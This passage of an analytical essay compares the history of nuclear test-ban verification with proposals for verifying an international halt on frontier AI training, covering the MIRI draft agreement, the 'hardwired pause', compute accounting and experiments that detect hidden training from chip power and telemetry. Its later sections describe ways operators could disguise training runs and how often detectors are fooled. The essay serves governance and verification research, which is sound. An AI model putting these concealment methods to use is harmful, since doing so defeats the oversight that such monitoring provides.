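The UN General Assembly voted unanimously in November 1993 to negotiate the treaty (Hall 2026, *30 years later*), and talks began in Geneva the following January. Seismology had been improving gradually for decades, and the Group of Scientific Experts had submitted its first report in 1978, so a sudden technical advance does not explain the timing.

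The political changes were much faster. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, without waiting for the global network. Corden attributes this to a declining reliance on nuclear weapons after the Cold War and a wider commitment to stop their spread. By the time the talks opened, the two countries that had tested most were negotiating over whether to make an existing halt permanent, which is an easier decision than stopping.

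The test ban was also part of a bargain over the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, which took effect in 1970, five countries kept their nuclear weapons while other members promised not to acquire any. In 1995 the members had to decide whether to extend it, and many states without nuclear weapons wanted a test ban in return. *Tried and tested* (Ajudeonu, Albalawi and colleagues, 2025) calls the ban a "critical bargaining chip" in the decision to extend the treaty indefinitely. Hall says the test-ban talks made serious progress only after that decision. The talks nearly lost momentum again when France and China announced final series of tests.

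Military demand for testing had also become a smaller obstacle to a ban. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs had insisted on continued underground testing. In 1995 the United States set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which uses computer simulation and experiments without nuclear explosions to check that old weapons still work. The program gave the weapons laboratories at least a partial substitute for testing.

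Verification research therefore played a smaller role, though still a valuable one. Negotiators finished in a little over two and a half years, with a tested network design from the start and a prototype running for most of that time. If they had needed another five or ten years to develop a design, the opportunity might have passed, as the hostility in the US Senate by 1999 suggests. One could object that negotiators included the treaty's other three sensor networks without twenty years of similar preparation, but they modelled those networks on the seismic one, and explosions in the air and the oceans had always been easier to detect.

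The Group of Scientific Experts does not seem to have persuaded governments that had other reasons to refuse the treaty. India, Pakistan and Egypt all sent experts to its early sessions, and none has ratified. The group is still a better model for AI verification than Vela in one respect, because scientists from rival states designed and tested the system together, whereas Vela was an American programme that Moscow had reasons to distrust.

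### Rejection in the Senate and nine missing ratifications

The Geneva conference works by consensus and failed to reach it in August 1996. Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September. The United States signed first, on 24 September.

In October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty after hurried hearings and three days of debate. Corden lists the main concerns: whether American weapons would remain reliable without testing, whether anyone could verify the treaty effectively, what a rival could gain from undetected cheating, and whether the treaty served American security at all. Seismology could help with the concern about verification and, to some extent, the one about undetected cheating.

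On 6 October 1999, the American Geophysical Union and the Seismological Society of America, which together represented about 4,000 seismologists, issued their first joint statement, which AIP's *American Geophysical Union Statement on Monitoring the Test Ban Treaty* (1999) reproduces in full. The societies expected the finished network to detect all events of about magnitude 4 or above, equivalent to roughly 1 kiloton, and to locate them within 1,000 square kilometres. They considered muffled tests credible only for countries with long experience of testing, and only up to a few kilotons. They also said that no country could rely on hiding a whole programme of tests.

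A senator could have believed all of this and still voted against the treaty, because it bans nuclear explosions of any size. The societies said only that the monitoring network, which was still largely planned, would detect explosions down to about 1 kt. Jeffrey Park, a Yale seismologist who helped present the statement, acknowledged that verification would always be impossible below some level. Seismologists had no special authority on whether tests below that level mattered, which was a question about weapons and strategy.

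Since then, the treaty organisation has built most of the network, and the case for verification has become stronger. The 2012 National Research Council report found monitoring to be much better than experts had foreseen ten years earlier. It also concluded that Russia or China would probably need several multi-kiloton tests before deploying a strategic weapon outside the range of designs they had already tested, and that monitors should be able to detect those tests. The United States still has not ratified the treaty. In 2025 it cast its first vote against a UN resolution related to the treaty, and was the only country to oppose that resolution.

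American ratification alone would not bring the treaty into force. Its drafters required ratification by 44 named states that had nuclear weapons, power reactors or research reactors. By August 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, according to Gungor (2026), in *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*. Nine of the 44 were still missing:

- The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified.
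- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.
- Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

Kommersant's article *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) explains that Moscow withdrew to put itself on the same footing as Washington, a motive unrelated to monitoring. It also notes that 179 ratifications would have been more than enough for almost any other treaty. Governments have therefore built and paid for most of a verification system for a ban that is not legally in force. The ban has still had an effect. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996 and fewer than a dozen since, and all the acknowledged later tests were by the three countries that never signed.

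### What the stations recorded on 22 June 2020

Liang notes that Thomas DiNanno's February 2026 speech was the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. The full text is in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). DiNanno spoke of yields "in the hundreds of tons" only for tests he said China was preparing, and gave no yield for the decoupled test he said China conducted in 2020.

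The CTBTO (2026) said the same day that it had found nothing consistent with a nuclear test, even after more detailed analysis. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the time as 9:18 GMT and the magnitude as 2.75. The organisation then added that its stations had recorded "two very small seismic events", 12 seconds apart. It said they were far below the 500-tonne level and that, from these data alone, "it is not possible to assess the cause of these events with confidence".

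The two statements from Vienna are compatible, because the stations recorded signals that were too weak to show the characteristics of a nuclear test. The organisation's estimated locations for the two events are about 60 km apart, though locations estimated from such weak signals are uncertain. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) identifies the station behind the American claim as PS23 in Kazakhstan, which is part of the treaty's network.

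By a rough calculation, a magnitude of 2.75 could mean a yield of a little over 5 tons. The formula that seismologists found for the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, with Y in kilotons, gives log Y = (2.75 − 4.45)/0.75 = −2.27. If the explosion took place in a cavity, the true yield would be that figure multiplied by the decoupling factor. Liang cites factors of 20 to 40 for hard rock and 70 for salt, from the 2012 National Research Council report.

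| If the event was an explosion | Approximate yield |
|---|---|
| Packed tightly into rock | 5 tons |
| In a cavity in hard rock | 110 to 220 tons |
| In a cavity in salt | 380 tons |

These figures come from applying a formula for much larger explosions far outside its range and to a different site. China's tests at Lop Nor, its former test site, were in granite and other rock, so the salt figure is the least relevant. The calculation shows that a muffled test of a hundred tons or more could have produced a signal this weak, but not that such a test took place.

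Yeaw said there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion," according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). NORSAR, the Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found the same signal and agreed that its P-waves were strong compared with its S-waves, as an explosion's often are. But earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially in records from a single good station, and NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive either way. China's foreign ministry called the charge groundless and a pretext for new American tests.

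Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, argues that the alleged test is more significant because a magnitude of 2.75 is far too large for the very low-yield experiments that governments usually argue about. He is right about the size if the event was a nuclear explosion, but the magnitude cannot establish that it was one. The public evidence does not settle the question, and the US government may have other, unreleased intelligence.

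If the treaty had been in force in 2020, another state could have demanded an explanation and asked for an inspection. More stations nearby would also have helped. China is due to host 12 of the network's facilities, but only five of them were certified when Floyd first visited the country.

### Tests too small for any seismograph

Some disputes concern explosions far smaller than this. The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, but the nuclear powers have largely settled on a "zero-yield" reading, which forbids any test with a self-sustaining chain reaction but allows experiments that stay just short of one. Since 2019 the United States has accused Russia, and less firmly China, of exceeding this limit. Russia has made similar accusations against the United States. A test can also exceed the limit by accident. Chalmers and Wingo cite declassified American intelligence about a Chinese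 experiment that went out of control in 1993.

In these experiments, conventional explosives squeeze a piece of plutonium inside a steel vessel. The number of neutrons N changes according to dN/dt = αN. The zero-yield reading permits the experiment if α stays below zero, so that the reaction dies away, and prohibits it if α rises above zero even for an instant, because the reaction then grows by itself. A prohibited experiment may release no more energy than a few grams or kilograms of TNT, too little for a distant seismograph to detect.

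de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy*, studied what inspectors could learn by visiting afterwards. Fission leaves radioactive products in the vessel, and these emit gamma rays that pass through its wall. In principle, the ratio of their gamma rays to those from the leftover plutonium rises with the yield. But it also depends on things that the host may not disclose, such as the mass of plutonium, the shielding and the time since the test. The researchers simulated 66 million combinations of such conditions and trained a machine-learning model to estimate the yield from 82 of these ratios.

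For measurements a month to a year after the test, the average error was 12.4 percent. The model could classify tests as above or below a limit of 1 kg of TNT with more than 95 percent accuracy, even for tests within 100 g of the limit. The results come entirely from simulations, and the simulated detector is 20 cm from the vessel, so the host would have to give inspectors very close access to a secret experiment.

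Even a perfect measurement of yield would not show whether a state had met the zero-yield standard. The standard depends on whether α rose above zero, and gamma-ray measurements do not show this directly. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues suggest that a small limit on yield could be easier to verify. Such a limit would permit some experiments that the nuclear powers now regard as forbidden, but inspectors could check compliance with it.

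## What inspectors would have to see under a halt on AI training

An AI halt would limit the size of training runs rather than ban them all, so monitors would have to judge how large a run was as well as whether one took place. Monitors had to do the same for nuclear tests under the 1974 treaty. Two proposals are detailed enough to show what monitors of an AI halt would need to see.

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. MIRI believes that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, would most likely kill everyone if companies built it under present conditions. The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of existing models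 that uses more than 10²³ FLOP, possibly for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would run the agreement.

The second is the "hardwired pause", which more than two dozen researchers proposed in October 2026. For about ten years, states would stop making chips that can train frontier models. They would instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain the plan in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (Nautilus).

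### How long a forbidden run would take

Both proposals depend on the fact that large training runs need many chips for a long time:

training time = total FLOP / (number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip)

MIRI's draft measures computing power in units of one Nvidia H100, a chip that can perform 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data. This calculation assumes that 40 percent of their capacity does useful work, so each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. It also assumes that this share is the same for clusters of any size, which overstates the output of the largest ones.

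The other figure needed is the size of a frontier run. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. At the H100 rate, 100,000 chips would perform about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in four months. Astra's total was probably higher, since newer chips are faster.

| H100-equivalent chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
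|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | 9½ months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 4 months |

The draft would let anyone keep up to 16 chips outside monitored sites, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and his colleagues calculate that 16 chips would need two years to reach the training limit, rather than five, because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation. By either estimate, a forbidden run on a permitted cluster would be very slow.

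Scale therefore helps inspectors with hidden sites, where a cheat has few chips and needs a lot of time, but it makes declared sites harder to police. A data centre with 100,000 chips could cross the draft's limit overnight, so an inspector who visited monthly would probably miss it. The same data centre would have to train for months to match Astra, and occasional visits would have a good chance of catching that.

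### Four subgoals and six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four subgoals. The first two concern computing that an operator has declared, and the other two concern undeclared computing.

- **1A.** Operators produced their declared models and outputs in the way they claim.
- **1B.** The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require.
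- **2A.** Operators have accounted for all the computing at known data centres.
- **2B.** Nobody has hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could break the rules.

Baker and his co-authors describe six layers of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network cables between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could start on these last three with little preparation. Baker and his co-authors expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until engineers substantially improve them.

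They call the layers "largely independent", which matters because checks catch more violations between them when they don't all miss the same ones. Suppose, for illustration, that whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each caught half of all violations. If they failed independently, together they would catch seven out of eight. But a small, loyal team could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. If those two always failed together, the three layers would catch only three out of four.

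The framework covers violations that use thousands of chips for several months. That scale fits the hardwired pause well, but a training run just above MIRI's limit could be far smaller.

### The draft agreement

The draft gives states 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into declared facilities. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Each state would submit a register giving the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of the chips, and update it at least every 90 days. States would also announce any transfer 14 days ahead. Broken chips would count as working until monitors certified their destruction.

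| Subgoal | What monitors must see | Who looks | What is left to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Code, data and estimated compute for every run above 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the coalition's technical staff | All runs below 10²² FLOP |
| 1B | Use of approved training methods only, and no worrying capabilities in the resulting model | The same inspectors and staff | That the approved methods are safe and the tests find dangerous abilities |
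| 2A | What the registered chips are doing, or that they are off | Inspectors, with cameras and sensors | That lighter checks at sensitive military sites are enough |
| 2B | Chip production, sales records, power use and signs of secret construction | Domestic authorities, the technical staff, and American and Chinese intelligence | That no state hides chips from its own search |

Declared training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would be the easiest part to check, because inspectors from both countries would have to approve each run in writing before it started. They would see the training code and have supervised access to the data. The operator would also have to give the technical staff saved copies of the model on request.

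It is much harder to show that a large data centre is doing nothing else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which an operator records what its chips do and a verifier reruns some of the work on computers that both sides trust. The operator then tries to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. At the rate used above, 10²⁴ FLOP is about 0.08 percent of what 100,000 chips can do in a year, or the work of about 80 chips. To rule out a run of that size, the accounts would have to be accurate to better than one part in a thousand. An Astra-sized run would leave nearly a third of the year's capacity unaccounted for.

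Scher and Thiergart think a limit on network bandwidth is more promising. Chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running one. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. They would need physical access but would not have to read any code. The slow connections would prevent the whole data centre from training one large model efficiently. But at the rate used above, a single group of 128 chips could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months. Under the draft's limit, inspectors would need smaller groups or some way of checking what each group was doing.

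When monitors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the draft requires the operator to switch the chips off and inspectors to keep confirming that they are off. This fallback needs little new technology, but it stops permitted uses too.

The draft relies on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (visits to suspicious places at another state's request) to find covert sites. Scher and his colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are hard to hide and agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A hidden cluster of 100 chips could cross the limit in under ten months, so the draft forbids runs that they doubt anyone would find.

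The draft's deliberately low limit of 10²⁴ FLOP partly answers this objection. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about three times that much compute, so one secret run at the limit would probably produce something weaker than models already in use, provided that training methods had not improved much. The draft restricts research partly to prevent such improvement. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a state could develop new methods on a small secret cluster, then use them for larger training runs on its monitored chips. Inspectors might catch the second step by checking the methods used in every approved run.

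The draft's rules for challenge inspections could also be a problem, because they apparently let either the United States or China block an inspection of itself. An Executive Council, at first made up of only those two states, must approve these inspections, and its proactive decisions must be unanimous. Soviet delegates wanted a similar veto in 1958, but the 1996 treaty has none. Each government could still use its own intelligence and treat a refusal as evidence, but a refusal would not show what was inside the building.

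### The hardwired pause

Under the proposed hardwired pause, the chips themselves are meant to prevent most violations. A chip that can't efficiently perform the operations training requires is of little use for training, whoever controls it. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by three of the researchers behind the proposal, gives the example of chips with an approved model's weights built into the circuits. Such chips already exist, but buyers have had little reason to want them because better models keep replacing old ones.

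Holliday calls the plan a template that states could adapt, so some entries below on who would look are inferences from how the plan works.

| Subgoal | What monitors must see | Who looks | What is left to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Declared research on training-capable chips in special "preserves" | International staff | That the declared work is all the work |
| 1B | That new chips cannot practically train, and run only approved models if the rules require it | Engineers whom both sides accept, with access to designs and finished chips | That nobody finds a workaround |
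| 2A | That older chips do no frontier training until states phase them out, and that factories make only permitted chips | Each side's inspectors, and monitors at the factories | Verification tools that are still in development |
| 2B | Where existing chips are, and who buys the machines and materials to make more | Both states' intelligence agencies, tax authorities and governments of supplier countries | Chips missing from the census |

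New chips are the easiest to control. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits, and shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on one German company, Zeiss, for its mirrors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and concludes that nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips.

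Monitors must also be sure that the new chips are inference-only. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work warns that a determined state might be able to train models, though inefficiently, on the inference chips now on sale. Their makers designed them for fast inference, not to resist misuse. Monitors would have to examine the new chip's design and then confirm that the factory had followed it. Baker and his co-authors list comparing a scanned chip with its design files as an unsolved research problem. Building one model into the circuits would make the check easier, but owners could then use the chip only for that model.

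Finding the chips that companies have already bought may be the weakest part of the plan. *The Closing Window* (2026) rates this as considerably harder than tracking new production. Fithian argues that AI chips are expensive business equipment and leave long paper trails in sales records and tax returns. Those records should work well for a government searching its own country. They would reassure a rival less, because the government that controls the tax records may itself be hiding chips. Chipmakers' records would be better evidence, because many chipmakers are in other countries.

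The census would also have to be very complete. Tim Fist estimates that the world holds about 20 million AI chips. A census that missed 1 percent of them would miss 200,000, about twice the number that trained Astra. That figure overstates the danger, because most of the missing chips would probably be scattered among many owners and some would be old or broken. But a state with a few years to prepare could try to gather the missing chips in one place.

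Fithian thinks the scale of the forbidden activity makes up for much of this. He and his co-authors expect that a cheat would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to get significantly beyond Astra, and would have to pretend to use them for something else. According to Fithian, China as a whole has less hardware than OpenAI. A forum post, *Is a pause enforceable?*, draws a similar but more cautious conclusion from eight such proposals. It finds that a pause is enforceable as long as a forbidden run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that active concealment could raise this threshold. The hardwired pause starts well above the threshold, but more efficient training methods would narrow the gap every year.

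The hardwired pause also has an advantage if a state openly breaks the agreement. Under MIRI's draft, a government could expel the inspectors and start training the same day on chips it already had, whereas under the hardwired pause it would eventually have few suitable chips and would need to make more. *AI breakout time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that this delay matters more if states stop late. Existing models already help researchers build their successors, so a violator who starts from a more advanced model would have less work left and finish it faster. MIRI's draft sets a much lower limit on new training, but it lets people keep using the advanced models they already have.

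This advantage would take years to arrive, because states would keep running the old chips until factories had produced enough inference-only ones. Until then, states would need to verify what the old chips were doing, with much the same tools as under MIRI's draft.

### Whether inspectors would be enough today

Choussat and Khoja (2026), of the American research organisation the Center for AI Safety, argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that states do not need to wait for new technology. Under their proposed "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would have physical access to the hardware and could read, but not change, the companies' code, messages, experiment logs and records of chip use. Companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes, and inspectors could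 use AI systems to search them.

This would probably catch a company that was training a frontier model against its government's wishes. A cheating government would be harder to catch, because inspectors would rely on records from systems that the government itself runs. Western delegates had the same worry in 1958 about earthquake stations on Soviet soil. An Astra-sized run would be hard to leave out of the records, because inspectors could see 100,000 chips drawing power for months with no recorded work to explain it. The work of 80 chips would be much easier to leave out. Choussat and Khoja's claim is therefore more convincing for the hardwired pause than for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

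Choussat and Khoja also assume that both governments would grant this access. They point out that American and Russian inspectors spent more than two decades counting warheads at each other's bases. But an inspector who reads an AI company's code may learn how to build its models, a risk that counting warheads does not carry. Choussat and Khoja reply that states can steal these secrets anyway, through bribed employees and cyberattacks. Governments that believed this would lose little by opening the companies to inspectors, but those that spend heavily on protecting such secrets may not believe it. Any American or Chinese leader would also find it hard to defend handing them over.

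A halt might require less access than the rules Choussat and Khoja want inspectors to enforce. Those rules draw fine distinctions, such as which skills a company may train into an existing model, so inspectors would have to read code and data to check compliance. To confirm that chips are off, or that the cables between them are too slow for large-scale training, inspectors need to enter the building but don't need to read the code.

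Their third assumption is that hidden projects would be few and small. For this they rely on chip makers' records, satellite images and electricity use, so they face the same census problem as the hardwired pause. A government could also move its work to a military site and refuse entry. If others knew about the site, they would see the refusal and could respond with sanctions or sabotage, but by then the agreement would already be in serious trouble.

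The argument for waiting rests largely on estimates by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers in a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security, which MIRI's draft cites. They expected ideal security mechanisms inside AI chips to take two to five years to develop, and less secure but possibly workable versions to take months. They assumed an opponent with a government's skills that would try to break the mechanisms in secret but would suffer badly if caught. In November 2025 Scher and his colleagues knew of no significant progress, so they counted the two to five years from then.

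States would also have to install the mechanisms in data centres. Scher and his colleagues hope that engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if states were already tracking them, for a total of three to seven years including development. Waiting for new chips could take four years after development instead of one or two. Scher and Thiergart described a somewhat faster option, a secure processor beside each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could record what is in the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then retrofit it. All of these figures are expert judgements, and nobody has yet tried to defend such devices against a hostile government at this scale.

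The two-to-five-year estimate is for a system that monitors chips remotely, wherever they are, without foreign inspectors constantly in the building. It is compatible with the claim that inspectors could start now. Scher and Thiergart themselves say that inspectors could do so if states let them in, and that more access can often make up for missing technology. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much access governments would grant.

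If companies and governments would grant inspectors only a little access, a halt could still begin with switched-off chips. Inspectors can confirm that a building is drawing almost no power without learning anything about the models inside. Switching off the chips would be an enormous sacrifice for companies and governments, because they would lose the use of their existing AI systems as well as the chance to train new ones. Better verification would let them turn more chips back on. The weaker methods that could be ready within months might be enough to start with if a forbidden training run had to be as large as Astra's, since a cheat would have to evade them continuously on a huge number of chips.

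None of these methods can find a chip that nobody has registered. Secure processors can report only from hardware that contains them, and inspectors can visit only the buildings they know about. Waiting several years for better technology would make the eventual census harder, because companies would keep buying chips, all of which would have to be found. Scher and Thiergart list the tracking of chips and their supply chain among the work that has to start early, and governments could begin it before agreeing on any limit.

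## Experiments that detect AI training from outside the computer

Under either halt plan, monitors would often need a discriminant to tell forbidden training from permitted inference on the same chips. Researchers published several experiments on possible discriminants in 2026. This work resembles the seismology of about 1960. The physics is plausible, but there are only a few recordings, from a handful of machines.

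### Why training has a rhythm

Operators train a large model on thousands of chips at once. Each chip processes its own share of the data and calculates how the model's numbers should change. The chips then exchange these results so that all of them apply the same change before starting the next round, a method called synchronous training. They draw about 30 percent less power during the exchange than while calculating. A round takes roughly a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls about once a second throughout the run.

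Inference has no common rhythm of this kind. Requests to a finished model arrive at irregular times and differ in length, and the software regroups them at every step, so the power fluctuations spread over a wide range of frequencies. Seismologists relied on a similar difference between fast and slow waves when they compared Ms with mb.

The rhythm becomes clearer as the number of chips grows. If N chips rise and fall together, the swing in their total power is N times that of one chip. If they fluctuate independently, the swings partly cancel and the total swing grows only as √N. For 10,000 chips, the synchronised swing is 100 times as large as the independent one. A single chip shows little of the rhythm because it has no other chips to wait for. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) report a ripple of a few watts on an Nvidia A100 drawing about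 370 watts.

### Measurements on single chips

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) looked for other signs of training that can be detected from a single chip. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. Their 930 recordings cover 17 openly available language models and 25 other conditions, such as sorting numbers or sitting idle.

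A statistical classifier sorted these recordings into training, inference and everything else with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not learned from. It recognised training mainly by a drop in current at the end of each round, when the chip updates the model's weights. The chip draws less current then because memory speed limits the update. One weakness is that the inference recordings cover models reading prompts but not writing answers.

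Gargiulo and Kulp then made another 680 recordings of training disguised by four methods. The methods cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent, so in the worst case a run would take more than three times as long. They tested the classifier on each method after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of the recordings for three methods, but only 48 to 88 percent for the fourth. An extra rule raised the detection rate for the fourth method to at least 98 percent. But they designed the rule for that method, so the improvement is weak evidence that the classifier would catch methods nobody has thought of yet.

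In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used counters that Nvidia already builds into its chips. These counters report nine quantities once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine chip models, a classifier using these readings distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2 percent accuracy and a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent.

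The two researchers also acted as both attacker and defender. In each of five rounds, they devised new ways to disguise training and then retrained the classifier to catch them. Its accuracy averaged 92.2 percent on disguises it had not been trained on. In the last round, they let the attacker study the classifier's inner workings, and the classifier caught 43 to 87 percent of these hardest cases. When training was spread over several chips, up to eight at a time, it caught at least 99.6 percent. That result is more relevant to a halt, since no frontier run fits on one chip, but eight chips is far fewer than the 100,000 a frontier run might use.

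A classifier fitted to one kind of chip could mislead on others, as the Nevada yield formula did in Kazakhstan. Rahman and Tajdari found that a classifier trained on recordings from eight chip models recognised undisguised work on a ninth with more than 99 percent accuracy, but one trained on a single consumer model often scored below 50 percent on data-centre chips. Inspectors would therefore need recordings from many kinds of chip. All nine chip models came from Nvidia, so the study does not show how well the method would work on Chinese designs.

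The counters' main weakness is that the operator's own software reads them and could report false values. The 98.2 percent figure assumes that tamper-resistant hardware protects the readings, but nobody has yet built such hardware to the necessary standard. Inspectors could avoid this problem by using their own electrical current probes, but they would have to install and guard one for every chip they wanted to monitor.

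### A meter for a whole data centre

Inspectors could more easily guard a power meter on the cable that feeds a building or a row of racks. Kimpson and colleagues studied whether readings from such a meter could reveal the rhythm of training. They had no recordings from a real data centre, so they simulated the readings. In each simulation, 90 percent of the computing power went either to one large training run or to inference, and the rest went to smaller training jobs.

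The rhythm is hard to detect because it drifts. Each round ends only when the slowest chip finishes, so overheating or a congested network can slow the whole run for seconds or hours. A test for one fixed frequency detected 98 percent of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23 percent when the rhythm typically varied by 0.4 cycles a second.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a moving tone. It has three steps:

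1. Cut five minutes of readings into overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. For each frame, measure how far the power at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second stands above the typical level in that range.
3. Find the path through the frames with the highest score, where score = average contrast along the path − a penalty for each change of frequency.

A real training rhythm produces a bright path that moves slowly. Inference produces scattered bright spots, and a path that jumps between them loses too much of its score to the penalty for jumping. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

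The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs at every level of rhythm drift tested, with the threshold set for a 1 percent false-alarm rate in each five-minute window. This detection rate was within four percentage points of the theoretical best for these simulations. A simple meter is enough, provided it takes two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second cut detection to 32 percent, because the high and low phases then mostly cancel out.

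The researchers also tried eight ways of concealing the rhythm, each at several strengths. In 43 of the 46 combinations, the method still detected training in at least 95 percent of windows. The strongest concealment hid 73 percent of windows, but over a full day the method detected 87 percent of the runs concealed this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per day of observation. Another kind hid 55 percent of windows, but the method detected every such run within six hours.

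In small training experiments, these two methods also needed more computation to produce an equally good model, 93 percent more for the strongest concealment and 267 percent more for the other. If the 93 percent increase held at the frontier, a run like Astra's would take about eight to twelve months instead of four to six. Concealing a run would then take extra effort, as decoupling a nuclear test did. But the experiments used a model with 30 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and nobody knows whether the increase would be similar for a large one.

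The test missed 13 percent of runs after a day of monitoring. Almost all of these looked so much like inference that the test would not have flagged them even over months of monitoring. Inspectors would need a different kind of evidence to detect them.

A detection would also be ambiguous, because the method responds to any strong, regular cycle. The source could be some kinds of bulk inference, ordinary scientific computing, or a small training run that the agreement allowed. The method can show that something like training is going on, but not whether the run is above the limit.

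### How much computation a meter can rule out

To enforce a limit, inspectors would need to estimate the amount of computation. Every operation uses energy, which suggests a simple calculation:

energy used = operations × energy per operation + overhead

Inspectors can measure the energy used, but the energy per operation varies widely. A second study, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), reports measurements on an A100 from about 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation, depending mainly on the chip's numerical format. Even within one common format, the values varied by a factor of two. A data-centre operator can change the computation from one hour to the next, whereas the rock under a nuclear test site stays the same.

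Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden computation could fit within this uncertainty, as a share of what the chip could do at full speed in the format of its declared work. The share can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format, and their upper bound is 1.16. This bound combines several worst cases that might not occur together. But in test runs they hid a share of 0.41 while keeping the total energy within what honest work could have used.

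The bound falls as inspectors learn more, and each row below adds to what they know in the row before. The last column estimates how long an operator might take to complete an Astra-sized run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP while staying within the uncertainty. These times are a rough extrapolation from one chip to 100,000 H100s and are not part of the original research.

| What inspectors know besides the meter reading | Hidden share they cannot rule out | Time for a hidden Astra-sized run |
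|---|---|---|
| The format of the declared work | 1.16 | 6 weeks |
| The energy the declared work needs, from re-running it | 0.34 | 4½ months |
| That hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two AI workloads tested | 0.071 | 22 months |
| That the chips were in use throughout, not cold | 0.059 | 26 months |

Even in the last row, a run at MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would fit within about two days. Energy measurements could therefore help enforce a halt on Astra-sized runs, but they are far too imprecise to enforce MIRI's limit. The results from the second row down also depend on inspectors knowing the chip's clock speed, which affects the energy per operation. Inspectors have no practical way to observe the clock speed yet, and without it, re-running the declared work leaves the bound at about 1.

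### Checking that declared work is all the work

The studies above test whether a signal looks like training. Inspectors could instead check whether it looks like the work the operator declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this approach on one H200 GPU, using 23.4 hours of current readings. Kimpson gave a detector recordings of only the permitted work, which was inference with one small model and idle time. The detector raised an alarm whenever the current differed from those recordings.

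The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, typically within three seconds of the start. It did so without learning from examples of training or disguises, which is a large advantage because inspectors cannot collect examples of tricks they have not imagined.

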